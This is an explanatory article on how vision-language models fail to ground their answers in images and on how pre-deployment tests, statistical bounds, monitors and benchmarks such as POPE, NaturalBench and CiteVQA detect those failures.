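# Pre-deployment detection of grounding failures in vision-language models: methods and limits

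## What a grounding failure is and what a test has to separate

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to caption photographs, read invoices, answer questions about charts and interpret medical scans. These uses all assume that the answer depends on the relevant content of the image, a property called grounding. (Some computer-vision work, including *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (2025), uses "visual grounding" for a different task, locating the object that a phrase refers to.) A grounding failure is an answer that is presented as coming from the image but that the image does not support or did not cause. Such an answer can still be correct, which is the main reason these failures are hard to find before release.

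### From pixels to an answer

Most current VLMs join a vision encoder to a large language model, which predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. The encoder first cuts the image into small squares called patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels (Vo, 2026, *From Pixels to Prompts*). It then converts each patch into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of layers where each vector takes in information from the others. In Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, an image of 896 by 896 pixels yields a grid of 64 by 64 patches, or 4,096 vectors. The model then averages neighbouring vectors to reduce the total to 256, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026).

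A small connecting network then converts the encoder's vectors into a form the language model can use. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) used a single matrix in their model LLaVA: *H* = *W* · *Z*, where *Z* holds the encoder's output, *W* is a matrix learned in training, and *H* holds vectors of the same length as the language model's word vectors. Qwen3-VL, a family of open models from Alibaba, uses a two-layer network that also merges each two-by-two block of image features into one "visual token" (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). In the preceding generation, Qwen2.5-VL, the patch vectors then sit in the language model's context just as word vectors do, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026). A minority of designs keep the image out of the token sequence, and the language model's layers access it through a separate mechanism called cross-attention.

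The language model then computes a probability for every possible next token, given everything in its context. Nothing in this process requires an image, so if the image is removed, the context gets shorter but the model still produces an answer.

Training could teach the model to decline in that situation, but the usual training does not, according to *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026). The usual training rewards the model for giving high probability to the reference answer, and every example comes with the right image. No example pairs a missing or mismatched image with a refusal, so training does not determine how the model responds to such an input. When the wording of a question already makes the answer likely, training barely penalizes the model for ignoring the image. The language model has also learned a great deal before it is connected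 to the vision encoder. Liu and colleagues started with a language model already trained on text, trained only the connecting matrix at first, and then updated the matrix and the language model together while keeping the vision encoder fixed.

Measurements inside the models fit this account, though they vary in strength. *Look on Demand* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-8B gives more attention to text tokens than to visual ones when it produces the first token of an answer. Attention is the weighting that decides how much each token draws on the others. This result is weak evidence alone, since a few visual tokens could carry all the information a question requires. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*. They asked the same question about the number of legs for both pictures in pairs such as a normal ostrich and one edited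 to have three legs. In many cases where the model gave the familiar count for the edited picture, a small classifier trained on its middle layers could recover the true count, while the later layers favoured the familiar one. In these cases, the visual information had reached the language model but had not determined the answer.

### One X-ray, four failures

Suppose a hospital's software sends a VLM a chest X-ray with the question "Is there pneumonia, and where?" The X-ray shows pneumonia in the lower right lung and nothing else of note.

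| Failure | What happened | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Invented object | The film arrived; the model added something that is not on it | "Yes, in the lower right lung. There is also a pacemaker." |
| Misread detail | The film arrived and influenced the answer, but the model got a feature wrong | "Yes, in the lower left lung." |
| Answer from the language prior | The film arrived and had no influence on the answer | "Yes, in the lower right lung." |
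| Mirage | The upload failed and the model received only the question | "The X-ray shows pneumonia in the lower right lung." |

A radiologist who compares the answers with the film will catch the pacemaker and the wrong lung. Both count as object hallucination. The term first meant invented objects, but it now also covers attributes and relations that are absent from an image the model received.

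The other two answers are correct. The first comes from a language prior, which is what the question's wording and general knowledge make likely without the image. Here the prior leads to the correct answer because doctors tend to ask about pneumonia when they suspect it, and the lower right lung is a common place for it. The model would have given the same answer for a healthy patient. The mirage also happens to match the film, although the model never received it.

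Accuracy does not distinguish these cases from real reading, because it measures whether an answer matches the reference, not where the answer came from. If 700 of the 1,000 films in a test set show pneumonia, a model that always answers "yes" scores 70%. A model that reads the films and correctly classifies 70% of the sick patients and 70% of the healthy ones gets the same score, but only the first model misdiagnoses every healthy patient. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, add that harder questions do not solve the problem, since a question can be difficult and still answerable from its text. Asking the model to explain itself does not solve it either. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, found that models working without an image describe one that would support the chosen answer, and that these descriptions look no different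 from descriptions of real pictures.

*Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) showed that a system could answer many questions in the VQA dataset from the text alone. VQA was the standard collection for visual question answering in the mid-2010s, with 614,000 questions about some 204,000 images. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" scored 87%. One cause was that the people writing the questions were looking at the images, so they asked about clock towers only where there was one. A model that received no images scored 48%, against 60% for the winner of the 2016 VQA challenge. Goyal and colleagues then rebalanced the data. For each question, they showed workers 24 similar images and asked for one to which the question still applied but with a different answer, so that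 a text-only system had to get one of each pair wrong. Workers found no suitable image for 22% of the questions, for instance when the question called for a banana that was not yellow, and about 9% of the new images ended up with the old answer. Every model trained on the original data did worse on the balanced set. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017) redistributed the questions so that the common answers differed between training and test. For sport questions, "tennis" was the most common answer in one and "skiing" in the other. All the models tested on this split lost accuracy sharply. Four years after the rebalanced set was released, *Loss re-scaling VQA* (2020) was still discussing the bias left in it.

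### What "mirage" means in different papers

Asadi and colleagues introduced the term "mirage" for cases where a model describes visual input it never received, without any sign that it is unsure or making an assumption. They contrast this with hallucination, in which the model adds false detail to a task it has otherwise understood correctly. In a mirage, the task itself is false because there is no image. If a model is told the image is missing and asked to guess, no answer it gives counts as a mirage under this definition.

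Later papers use the term more broadly. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) applies it to both blank images and real but irrelevant ones, as do Ahmed and colleagues. This makes practical sense because a hospital can attach another patient's film as well as lose one, and the reply to the wrong film looks just as normal. A model needs quite a lot of visual skill, though, to detect that a chest X-ray shows something other than what the question assumes, while detecting a missing image takes none.

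In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) change the use of "mirage" again, applying it to answers that a model gives when it has the correct image. They call an answer mirage-like if the model gives the same answer without the image and the two responses are worded very similarly. They acknowledge that this is a proxy, because nobody can directly observe whether the image affected the answer. The definition also covers much of what the table above lists as an answer from the language prior. Ben-Levi and colleagues suspect that the label covers two processes. In one, the model answers straight from the text, and in the other, it forms something like an internal picture that no input supports. They leave the causal test to future work.

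### The parts of a test

A pre-release test needs inputs, an oracle (the rule, person or model that decides whether an answer is wrong), a score, and a threshold for acting on the score. Ahmed and colleagues' design shows how much depends on each.

They put every question to the model four times, each time with a different image: the proper one, an all-black one, a real one from the same domain, and one from another domain. For the pneumonia question, these could be the patient's film, a black rectangle, someone else's chest film and a scanned invoice. The same-domain image is the difficult input, both to construct and to answer, because it might happen to show what the question asks about. An audit of 3,000 such pairs in their training data found two where this was plausible.

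The oracle is harder to get right. Asadi and colleagues used a simple version, a language model that reads only the response and checks whether it expresses uncertainty. This rule fails on wrong images because a response that correctly identifies the picture as an invoice sounds confident, so the judge counts it as a mirage. Ahmed and colleagues therefore gave a second judge a caption of the image the model had actually received. They checked both judges against 420 responses labelled by people who did not know the verdicts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement with the labels was 0.63 for the judge with captions and 0.47 for the one without. Even the better judge labelled too many responses as mirages, and people disagreed with about four in ten of its positive verdicts. The labellers also disagreed with each other, on 46 of 140 responses to same-domain wrong images and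 13 of 140 responses to blank ones.

A mirage rate alone is easy to game, because a model that refuses every request never produces a mirage. A test therefore also has to count false abstention, which is declining to answer when the image does support an answer. Published mirage rates have different denominators. Asadi and colleagues divide by questions asked without an image, and Ahmed and colleagues by questions asked with a blank or wrong one. Miah and colleagues divide by all inputs, including valid ones; three quarters of their inputs are invalid, so their rate cannot exceed 75%. If a system wrongly accepts 20% of invalid inputs, its rate on their test set is 15%. In a clinic where one request in a thousand lacks its proper image, the same system would make this error on 0.02% of requests. Only the 20% rate can be expected to hold in another setting, and only if the invalid inputs are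 of similar kinds.

Setting the threshold requires judging how bad each kind of error would be. Ahmed and colleagues set one of their filters to let through 95% of valid images, which fixes the share of valid images rejected and accepts whatever mirage rate results. Miah and colleagues use a threshold to decide whether to show a user a particular answer, and "pre-release" in their paper refers to that moment. A developer about to ship a model might use one to decide whether to train the model further, restrict its medical use or delay its release.

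### What the tester can get at

Someone who can only send inputs and read answers can still test grounding by removing or swapping the film and checking whether the answer changes. But the answer can stay the same even when the model uses the film. If the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", answers with and without the film will often agree by chance, and a model that reads the film properly will agree with the prior whenever the prior is right.

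Output probabilities can show that an image affected the model even when its answer stays the same. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.80 without the film and 0.97 with it. Ahmed and colleagues define the difference between the logarithms of these probabilities as the image's "evidence advantage", which is about 0.19 here. Their formal measure of grounding likewise uses probabilities, comparing whole answer distributions across images. A tester without access to probabilities can approximate them by asking the same question many times. Asadi and colleagues put each of their diagnostic questions to one model 200 times to see how its answers were distributed. This works for short answers but takes a lot of computation for long ones.

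A tester with access to a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from them whether an answer is mirage-like or which answer the image supports. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it, as the three-legged ostrich shows. To test for use, Zhou and colleagues copied activations from the run with the edited picture into the run with the normal one, layer by layer, and measured how much the output changed. This requires the model's weights, which developers have for their own systems and anyone can download for open models. Outside testers of a closed model usually have only its text and, where the provider offers them, some of its probabilities.

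## What theory says tests can and cannot show

Standard training does not determine whether a VLM reads the image, and Ahmed and colleagues give a mathematical argument for this. They wrote it to justify a new training method, but it also explains why some tests cannot expose a model that ignores its images. Two older statistical results limit what a tester can conclude from a test with no failures and from an automatic alarm.

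### What a model loses by ignoring the image

Let *V* be an image, *Q* a question about it and *A* the reference answer, all drawn together from a body of data *D*. A model with parameters θ gives each possible answer a probability pθ(A | Q, V), where the bar means "given". Its average training loss is

L(θ) = E[−log pθ(A | Q, V)]

where E is the average over *D*. Even a perfect model cannot bring this loss below H(A | Q, V), the entropy, or remaining uncertainty, of the answer once the question and the image are both known. With only the question known, the remaining uncertainty is H(A | Q). Ahmed and colleagues call the difference the text-sufficiency of the data:

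β(D) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

The last expression, the conditional mutual information, measures how much the image adds to what the question already reveals about the answer. The name is slightly confusing, because β is small when the text is sufficient.

Text-sufficiency is a property of the data. To describe the model, Ahmed and colleagues define its grounding as

G(θ) = E[KL(pθ(· | Q, V) ‖ pθ(· | Q, V′))]

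V′ is a second image, drawn independently from the images that go with the same question, and the dot stands for the whole set of answer probabilities. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is the average, weighted by the first set, of the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's two probabilities, and it is zero only when the two sets are identical. G is therefore zero when swapping images never changes the answer probabilities. If such a model also has a loss within a small tolerance ε of the minimum, the paper calls it a "mirage solution".

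Proposition 1 shows how much ignoring the image raises the lowest achievable loss. The best possible model assigns each answer its true probability given the question and the image, so its loss is H(A | Q, V). The best model with G = 0 uses the true probability given the question alone, so its loss is H(A | Q). The difference is β(D). If β is smaller than ε, we cannot tell from the training loss whether a model reads images or ignores them.

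Suppose the text alone makes "yes" 95% likely and the image always settles the matter. A perfect reader has a loss of zero. An image-blind model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 every time, which costs 0.07 bits when the answer is "yes" and 4.32 bits when it is "no". The average is 0.95 × 0.07 + 0.05 × 4.32, or about 0.29 bits. If the model outputs its most likely answer, it scores 95% and gets every unusual case wrong. The same calculation for other proportions shows how quickly the penalty shrinks:

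| Share of cases where "yes" is correct | Score of the image-blind model | What the image adds (β) | Random questions needed for a 95% chance of at least one "no" case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 bit | 5 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.72 bits | 14 |
| 95% | 95% | 0.29 bits | 59 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.08 bits | 299 |

A test set drawn from the same source as the training data has the same weakness as the training loss. Adding more questions of the same kind will include more unusual cases, but choosing different images is what will raise the share of the score that depends on the image. Goyal and colleagues designed their rebalanced pairs, which give each question two images with different answers, to match the first row of the table.

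G also has limits as a target for testing. In the 95% example, a model that always gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99 has a G of about 0.62 bits. A model that reads the image equally well but then reverses every answer has the same G, because G measures how much the answer depends on the image, not whether it is correct. G also averages only over images that belong with the question, so it excludes blank images and other patients' films.

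Nobody knows the true probabilities behind a real data set, so β has to be approximated. Ahmed and colleagues tested five models on 4,751 questions from ten data sets, with and without the images. The images raised average accuracy by 77 percentage points on DocVQA, which has questions about scanned documents, and by 1 point on the illustrated questions of MedXpertQA, a medical benchmark. A small gain is hard to interpret. On MMMU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, the models did badly both without the images (6%) and with them (10%), and a limit on output length had cut off some long answers. The share of questions that at least one model answered correctly without the image is no more reliable. It was 61% for multiple-choice questions, but five models guessing at random would have reached about 70%. Ahmed and colleagues do not present any of these figures as an estimate of β.

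### What happens when there is no image

Proposition 2 concerns cases that training leaves out, where the image is missing or mismatched. Because these cases never enter the loss, two models can have identical losses and respond to a blank image in completely different ways. This part of the proposition is certain, and it means that no number of test questions with proper images can establish how a model behaves without one.

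The rest of the proposition describes what the model might do instead, and it rests on an assumption. Suppose the model fills the gap by averaging its answers over the images that its training data make likely for the question. In symbols,

pθ(a | q, ∅) = ∫ pθ(a | q, v) p̂(v | q) dv ≈ pθ(a | q, v*)

where *a*, *q* and *v* are a particular answer, question and image, ∅ is the missing image, p̂(v | q) is the model's learned sense of which images go with the question, and v* is the most likely of them. The integral is an average over possible images, and the final step replaces that average with the single most likely one. The model then answers as if it had filled in a typical picture. Since people tend to collect and ask about images that show something noteworthy, the filled-in X-ray would usually show disease, which matches the bias towards alarming findings that Asadi and colleagues reported.

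The probability of an answer depends on whether the final step averages over the likely images or uses only the most likely one. If 60% of the likely images call for "yes", averaging gives "yes" a probability of 60%, while using only the most likely image gives it nearly 100%. The two methods agree only when almost all of the probability falls on similar images.

Asadi and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about the assumption. They gave GPT-5.1 visual questions without the images, and in one condition also told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess. Accuracy was lower with this instruction on all three benchmarks. They suggest that the model works in two modes, and that without the instruction it uses patterns in the questions that people cannot easily detect. This fits the idea that a model proceeds as though an image were there, but it does not show that the model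 averages over images. The instruction could also have lowered accuracy for another reason, such as making the model more cautious.

Whether the assumption holds also affects how to read a test that removes the image. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026), a paper on training VLMs by reinforcement learning, shows that the information an image contributes equals the average KL divergence between the model's predictions with the image and its predictions averaged over images. If a model without an image averaged over the right images, a tester could measure this contribution by deleting the image and comparing the probabilities. Otherwise, the comparison also includes the effect of the missing input on the model, and on average it overstates how much information the image contributes.

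### From the theorem to the training

An obvious remedy for the problem in Proposition 1 is to add a loss term that an image-blind model does badly on. Theorem 1 covers one such term. The model receives a question, its reference answer and *K* candidate images, one of them correct and the others drawn from images that go with the same question. Each image's score is its evidence advantage over having no image, and the loss is low when the correct image scores higher than the others. An image-blind model gives every candidate the same score, so its loss is log *K*, the same as chance. A model that knows the true probabilities has a lower loss whenever β is above zero. Therefore, no image-blind model can minimize the ordinary loss plus any positive multiple of this term.

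This result identifies the exact best model, but its margin over other models can be small. The theorem also shows that no model can improve on log *K* by more than β(D). In the 95% example with five candidates, the loss is 2.32 bits for the image-blind model and 2.15 for a perfect reader. So the added term penalizes image-blindness only weakly in the same cases where the ordinary loss does. The theorem guarantees that G is positive at the optimum, but G is also positive for a model whose answers barely change with the image.

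The last part of Theorem 1 bounds the overall mirage rate when a filter passes only inputs whose scores exceed a threshold. The rate is at most the share of inputs that are blank times the rate at which blank inputs pass, plus the same product for unrelated images. If 1% of inputs are blank and 1% of those pass, while 2% are unrelated and 20% of those pass, the bound is 0.41% of all inputs. Under further assumptions about the scores, the pass rate for unrelated images falls exponentially as the gap between the scores of related and unrelated images grows.

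Ahmed and colleagues mainly used a different training procedure from the one in the theorem. Their method, TIDE, first adjusts the network that connects the vision encoder to the language model, without using answers, so that a question's representation is closer to that of its own image than to those of four others. It then trains the language model on each question with its proper image and with three invalid ones, for which the target is to decline. They state that the theorem does not apply to this two-stage procedure, and that the theorem's limit on the mirage rate does not apply to the filter they tested.

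In a preliminary study, they trained one model with the theorem's own loss, only as a diagnostic. On a sample of training questions, the model became much better at picking out the image that supported the reference answer. On test questions with blank or wrong images, it produced mirages almost as often as before. This is partly because the probability of the answer without an image is the same for all the candidate images and cancels out of the comparison, so the loss does not train the model to change how it responds when the image is missing. A model can therefore become more sensitive to the images it receives and still produce mirages when it receives none.

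Ahmed and colleagues drew five predictions from the theory, and most held in their tests with four versions of each input. Mirages on blank images nearly disappeared after the full training. They became rare on images from another domain, and those that remained were concentrated on wrong images from the same domain. The first stage of training alone did not bring mirages close to zero. The prediction that behaviour on valid images would be preserved held only partly, because the main model kept its accuracy but false abstention increased.

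These results are better evidence for the training method than for the theory behind it. Anyone would expect a model trained to decline blank images to do so, and wrong images that resemble the right ones are harder to reject under almost any theory. None of the five predictions tests whether models fill in a likely image. Proposition 1 needs no experiment because it is an identity about ideal models, which have unlimited data and can represent any set of probabilities. It does not establish where real training ends up. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that training favours the text, because the language model, already trained, can account for most answers before the visual pathway has learned much. They acknowledge that the proposition does not show that training selects an image-blind model. Real models are probably somewhere in between, as the three-legged ostrich example suggested.

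### What a test without failures proves

Suppose a developer puts *n* questions to a model and finds no grounding failures. If the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, a clean result has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate reasonably compatible with the result. Solving n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3 gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when *p* is small. After 300 clean tests, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. Getting below 0.1% takes 3,000 clean tests. For 99% confidence, the 3 in 3/n becomes 4.6.

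The bound applies only to the population that the tests were drawn from. If all 3,000 tests used the correct X-ray, the result does not bound the failure rate when an upload fails. If 30 of them used another patient's film, the bound for wrong-patient films is about 10%, even though the overall bound is 0.1%. The bound also assumes the tests are independent. If a film that causes an error on one question tends to cause errors on all of them, ten questions about each of 300 films are not 3,000 independent tests, and in the worst case they count as only 300.

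Medical researchers use the same bound for side effects that did not occur in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who combine such trials, recommends asking how thorough the methods of detection were. In a grounding test, the oracle is the method of detection. If it catches 80% of failures, a test that finds none bounds the rate of detectable failures at 3/n but the rate of all failures at 3.75/n. However large the sample, an oracle that only compares answers with a reference misses every correct answer that did not come from the image.

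Repeated testing weakens the result further. A model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests. If a developer runs ten fresh batches of 300 on that model, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will be clean, and the developer could report only that one. Reusing one batch is no better because, as *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) notes, the developer may already have adjusted the system to pass it. Ahmed and colleagues had seen 712 of their 1,000 test questions, or related material, during earlier development, so they reported results for the other 288 separately.

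*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) helps developers decide when to stop testing by bounding the probability that the next output will contain a kind of failure not yet seen. Good's classic 1953 estimate of this probability is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of tests, so eight such kinds in 1,000 tests suggest 0.8%. The 2026 bound remains valid however often developers check it and whenever they stop. It was applied to coding agents, not VLMs. It still requires test inputs that are either drawn independently from the conditions of use or related to those conditions in a known way, and a rule for deciding whether two failures are of the same kind. A hospital that does not know how often its software attaches the wrong film cannot meet the requirement on inputs.

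When failures are rare, a clean test result may provide little evidence about how rare they are. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares how likely a clean result is under two possible failure rates. A clean result on 520 tests is 0.77 times as likely if the rate is 0.1% as if it is 0.05%, so someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would then give the higher one a probability of about 43%. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, 458 clean tests are enough to shift the odds by a factor of ten towards the lower rate.

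Kaur also shows that choosing tests that sharply separate risky systems from safe ones is much more efficient than adding tests. If a procedure finds a failure 90% of the time in a risky system and only 10% of the time in a safe one, a single trial that finds nothing carries as much evidence as about 4,400 failure-free prompts at the 0.1% rate. Images that contradict the expected answer provide this kind of test for grounding. In the 95% example, a strictly image-blind model fails every unusual case, so one such case exposes it, but a random sample needs 59 questions for a 95% chance of including one. The failure rate on hand-picked images doesn't measure the rate in use, so a developer needs one test set to check whether the model uses the images and another to estimate how often it will fail.

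### How often an alarm is right

A monitor is a procedure that scores a single answer for likely grounding failure and flags the answer if the score passes a threshold. Two measures of its quality are sensitivity, the share of failures it flags, and specificity, the share of sound answers it does not flag.

If a VLM fails on 2% of its answers, a monitor with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity will raise mostly false alarms. Out of 10,000 answers, it flags 180 of the 200 failures and 980 of the 9,800 sound answers, so only about 16% of its 1,160 alarms are correct. If the VLM fails on one answer in 1,000, fewer than 1% of alarms are correct.

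Doctors face the same problem with diagnostic tests. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* gives the example of a blood test that is positive for about 86% of men with prostate cancer. The chance that a man with a positive result has cancer also depends on how common the disease is among the men who take the test, so a positive result alone does not make cancer almost certain.

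Test sets for monitors usually contain a far higher share of failures than real use does. If three quarters of the inputs are invalid, as in the test set of Miah and colleagues, and every invalid input counts as a failure, 96% of the same monitor's alarms are correct. Sensitivity and specificity change less between testing and real use. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats them as stable for practical purposes but notes that they can shift with the make-up of the population. For VLMs the shift could be large, because sensitivity is an average over different kinds of failure. A monitor that catches every blank image and 70% of wrong films has a sensitivity of 85% on an even mixture of the two, but 70% in a hospital where the only problem is wrong films.

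Sensitivity is also hard to measure on realistic data. If 2% of answers are failures, a random sample of 1,000 contains about 20. A monitor that catches 18 of these could have a true sensitivity anywhere from about 70% to 97%. Someone also has to label the failures, sometimes with a proxy like that of Ben-Levi and colleagues, and labeling errors carry over into both figures.

A monitor can still be useful when only 16% of its alarms are right, if an alarm only sends the answer to a person for review. In the example, that person would review 12% of all answers, which would include 90% of the failures, and the failure rate among the unflagged answers would drop from 2% to about 0.2%. If an alarm blocks the answer instead, the same monitor withholds a tenth of the sound answers. Its specificity would have to rise from 90% to about 98%, at the same sensitivity, for half of its alarms to be right.

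## Labelled question sets

The most common pre-release test for grounding failures is a fixed set of images and questions with known answers. A developer runs the model on the set and compares its answers with the labels. The test is easy to run and repeat, but how well the score measures grounding depends on what the set's designers controlled for. The earliest sets only checked for invented objects. Later designers arranged their questions so that a model could not score well by ignoring the image or answering from a fixed habit.

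### Counting invented objects

In 2018, Rohrbach and colleagues introduced CHAIR, a way of scoring image captions. A program picks out the objects that a caption mentions and checks them against a list of what is in the picture. The list comes from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which annotators marked 80 kinds of object. CHAIR gives two scores, one per object and one per caption:

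CHAIRᵢ = mentioned objects that are not in the image / all mentioned objects

CHAIRₛ = captions with at least one such object / all captions

Suppose a model correctly describes one photograph as "a dog on a couch", but describes another as "a dog, a cat and a chair" when there is no cat. CHAIRᵢ is 20% because one of the five mentioned objects is absent, and CHAIRₛ is 50% because one of the two captions contains an invented object.

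The second score depends heavily on caption length. If each mentioned object has a 5% chance of being invented, a caption with three objects has a 14% chance of containing an error, and one with fifteen has a 54% chance. A developer can improve the score by shortening the model's captions. CHAIR also gives full credit for correct guesses. A model that mentions chairs with every dining table will usually be right, and the score doesn't show whether it detected them in the image. In the X-ray example, this kind of count would catch the invented pacemaker. It would miss the wrong lung, which is an error of position, and the correct answer that came from the language prior.

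### Yes-or-no questions

POPE, from 2023, avoids the problem of caption length by asking directly, "Is there a chair in the image?" Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, describe the standard version. It uses 500 COCO images, each with three questions about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. There are three variants, which share the "yes" questions and differ in how they choose the absent objects:

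- The random variant picks any objects that annotators did not mark in the image.
- The popular variant picks the absent objects that are most common in the whole collection.
- The adversarial variant picks the absent objects that most often appear alongside the ones in the image.

For a photograph of a kitchen, the absent objects might be a giraffe (a random negative), a person (a popular negative) and a refrigerator (an adversarial negative). Adversarial negatives are the most useful for finding answers that come from expectation. One of the 17 models that Neuhaus and Hein tested, InternVL2.5-26B-MPO, wrongly answered "yes" to 7% of the random negatives and 34% of the adversarial ones. The images were the same, so the difference comes from which absent objects the questions named.

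Each variant has 1,500 "yes" questions and 1,500 "no" questions, so a model that always gives the same answer gets 50% of them right. POPE's main score, however, is F1, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are correct) and recall (the share of present objects that get a "yes"):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that always answers "yes" has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 0.67.

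| Strategy | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Always "no" | 50% | undefined | 0.00 | 0 |

None of these strategies uses the image. F1 ranks them differently because it gives no credit for correct "no" answers, which can also affect the ranking of good models. In Neuhaus and Hein's tests on the original labels, InternVL2.5-26B had the highest average F1, at 90.1%, but Ovis2-8B answered more questions correctly (90.5% against 89.5%). InternVL2.5-26B answered "yes" 54% of the time and Ovis2-8B 45.5%. Readers of a POPE result should look at the share of "yes" answers alongside the F1.

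### Attributes, relations and pairs

AMBER, also from 2023, extends both methods. Its yes-or-no questions cover attributes and relations as well as objects, so they could catch the answer that puts the pneumonia in the wrong lung. For captions, it adds three measures to CHAIR, described in *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The first is the share of responses with at least one invented object. The second, coverage, is how much of the annotated content a response mentions, which is low for a model that avoids errors by saying very little. The third is how often the objects a model mentions are on a list of things that people also tend to imagine.

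HallusionBench tests whether a model answers from the image or from general knowledge by pairing the same question with an original image and an edited one. If a chart ranks two countries by population and the edited copy swaps the bars, a model that answers from general knowledge will give the same answer both times and get one wrong.

NaturalBench applies the idea to unedited photographs, in groups of two images and two questions. Each question has a different answer for each image. With X-rays, a group could look like this:

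| Question | Film A: pneumonia, no pacemaker | Film B: pacemaker, no pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Is there pneumonia? | Yes | No |
| Is there a pacemaker? | No | Yes |

A model passes the group only if it gets all four answers right. A model that ignores the films answers each question the same way for both, so it gets exactly two of the four right and scores 50% accuracy without passing any groups. A model that ignores the question also fails, because it gives the same answer to both questions about a film. Goyal and colleagues' rebalanced pairs had one question and two images, so they did not rule out models that ignore the question.

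Someone who guesses "yes" or "no" at random each time has a 1 in 16 chance of passing (½ × ½ × ½ × ½). An image-blind model that samples its answers from its probabilities can do no better. If it answers "yes" to a question with probability *p*, it gets both films right with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most ¼, so its chance of getting both films right on two questions is at most ¼ × ¼. A tester can remove this chance by making the model always give its most likely answer.

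Group scores can be low even for models that do read the images. If a model gets 90% of single answers right and its errors are independent, it passes only 0.9⁴, or 66%, of four-answer groups. A group score of 66% therefore does not mean the model ignores the image a third of the time. A pass shows only that the model used some difference between the images. If film B came from a different scanner and looked darker, a model that had learned to associate dark films with pacemakers could pass without finding the device.

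### Scoring the evidence as well as the answer

All these sets score only the answer. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) also scores the evidence that the model cites. It has 1,897 questions about 711 PDFs, which average about 41 pages. A model has to follow each factual claim with a page number and the coordinates of a box around the paragraph, table or figure that supports it.

Language models wrote the questions. An automated procedure then hid one passage at a time from a strong model and marked the passage as crucial if the model could no longer answer. Ma and colleagues also ran each question through Qwen3-VL-235B without any document and discarded the ones it could answer. Experts who checked 200 of the resulting examples rated the evidence 4.91 out of 5 on average.

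A judge model scores the answer and the cited evidence from 0 to 5. A response passes if

answer score ≥ 4 and (evidence score ≥ 4 or recall ≥ 0.6)

Recall here is the share of crucial passages that the model's boxes match. A box matches if its overlap with the correct box is at least half of the area the two cover together. The alternative condition, the judge's evidence score, gives credit for a passage that supports the answer but is not on the list.

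| Model | Average answer score, out of 100 | Questions passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 86.1 | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 22.5% |

The first three models score almost the same on answers but are far apart once citations count. GPT-5.4 drops from 87.1 to 59.0, but the first number is an average of the judge's scores and the second is a percentage of questions, so the 28-point difference is not the share of questions with a right answer and a wrong citation. Ma and colleagues' breakdown of the failures gives a better estimate. Good answers that cited the wrong page or passage, or had no citation, made up 35% to 52% of a model's failures. If GPT-5.4 is in that range, it gave such answers on about 14% to 21% of all questions.

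The judge adds some uncertainty. On 200 responses, its average scores were close to those of human experts, with no statistically significant difference. But individual verdicts can differ even when the averages agree, and passing depends on each verdict reaching 4.

One of the paper's examples shows how hard a wrong citation is to interpret. GPT-5.4 was asked for the hourly rates in a contract if the client used every optional one-year extension. It gave the correct rates, starting at $170 for a technical lead, but cited a different pricing table, where the first-year rate was $145. It could not have got $170 from that table, so it most likely read the right one and then cited the wrong one. This is a serious fault for an accountant who wants to check the figure, but it is not evidence that the answer came from outside the document.

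Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels*, tested how much of the problem comes from asking for coordinates. They gave six open models the same pages and questions but asked for word-for-word quotations instead of boxes. A separate program then found the region that best matched each quotation. The share of good answers without adequate evidence fell from 82–97% to 39–65%, and answer quality barely changed. For these open models, then, much of what CiteVQA recorded as wrong evidence was difficulty in expressing a location.

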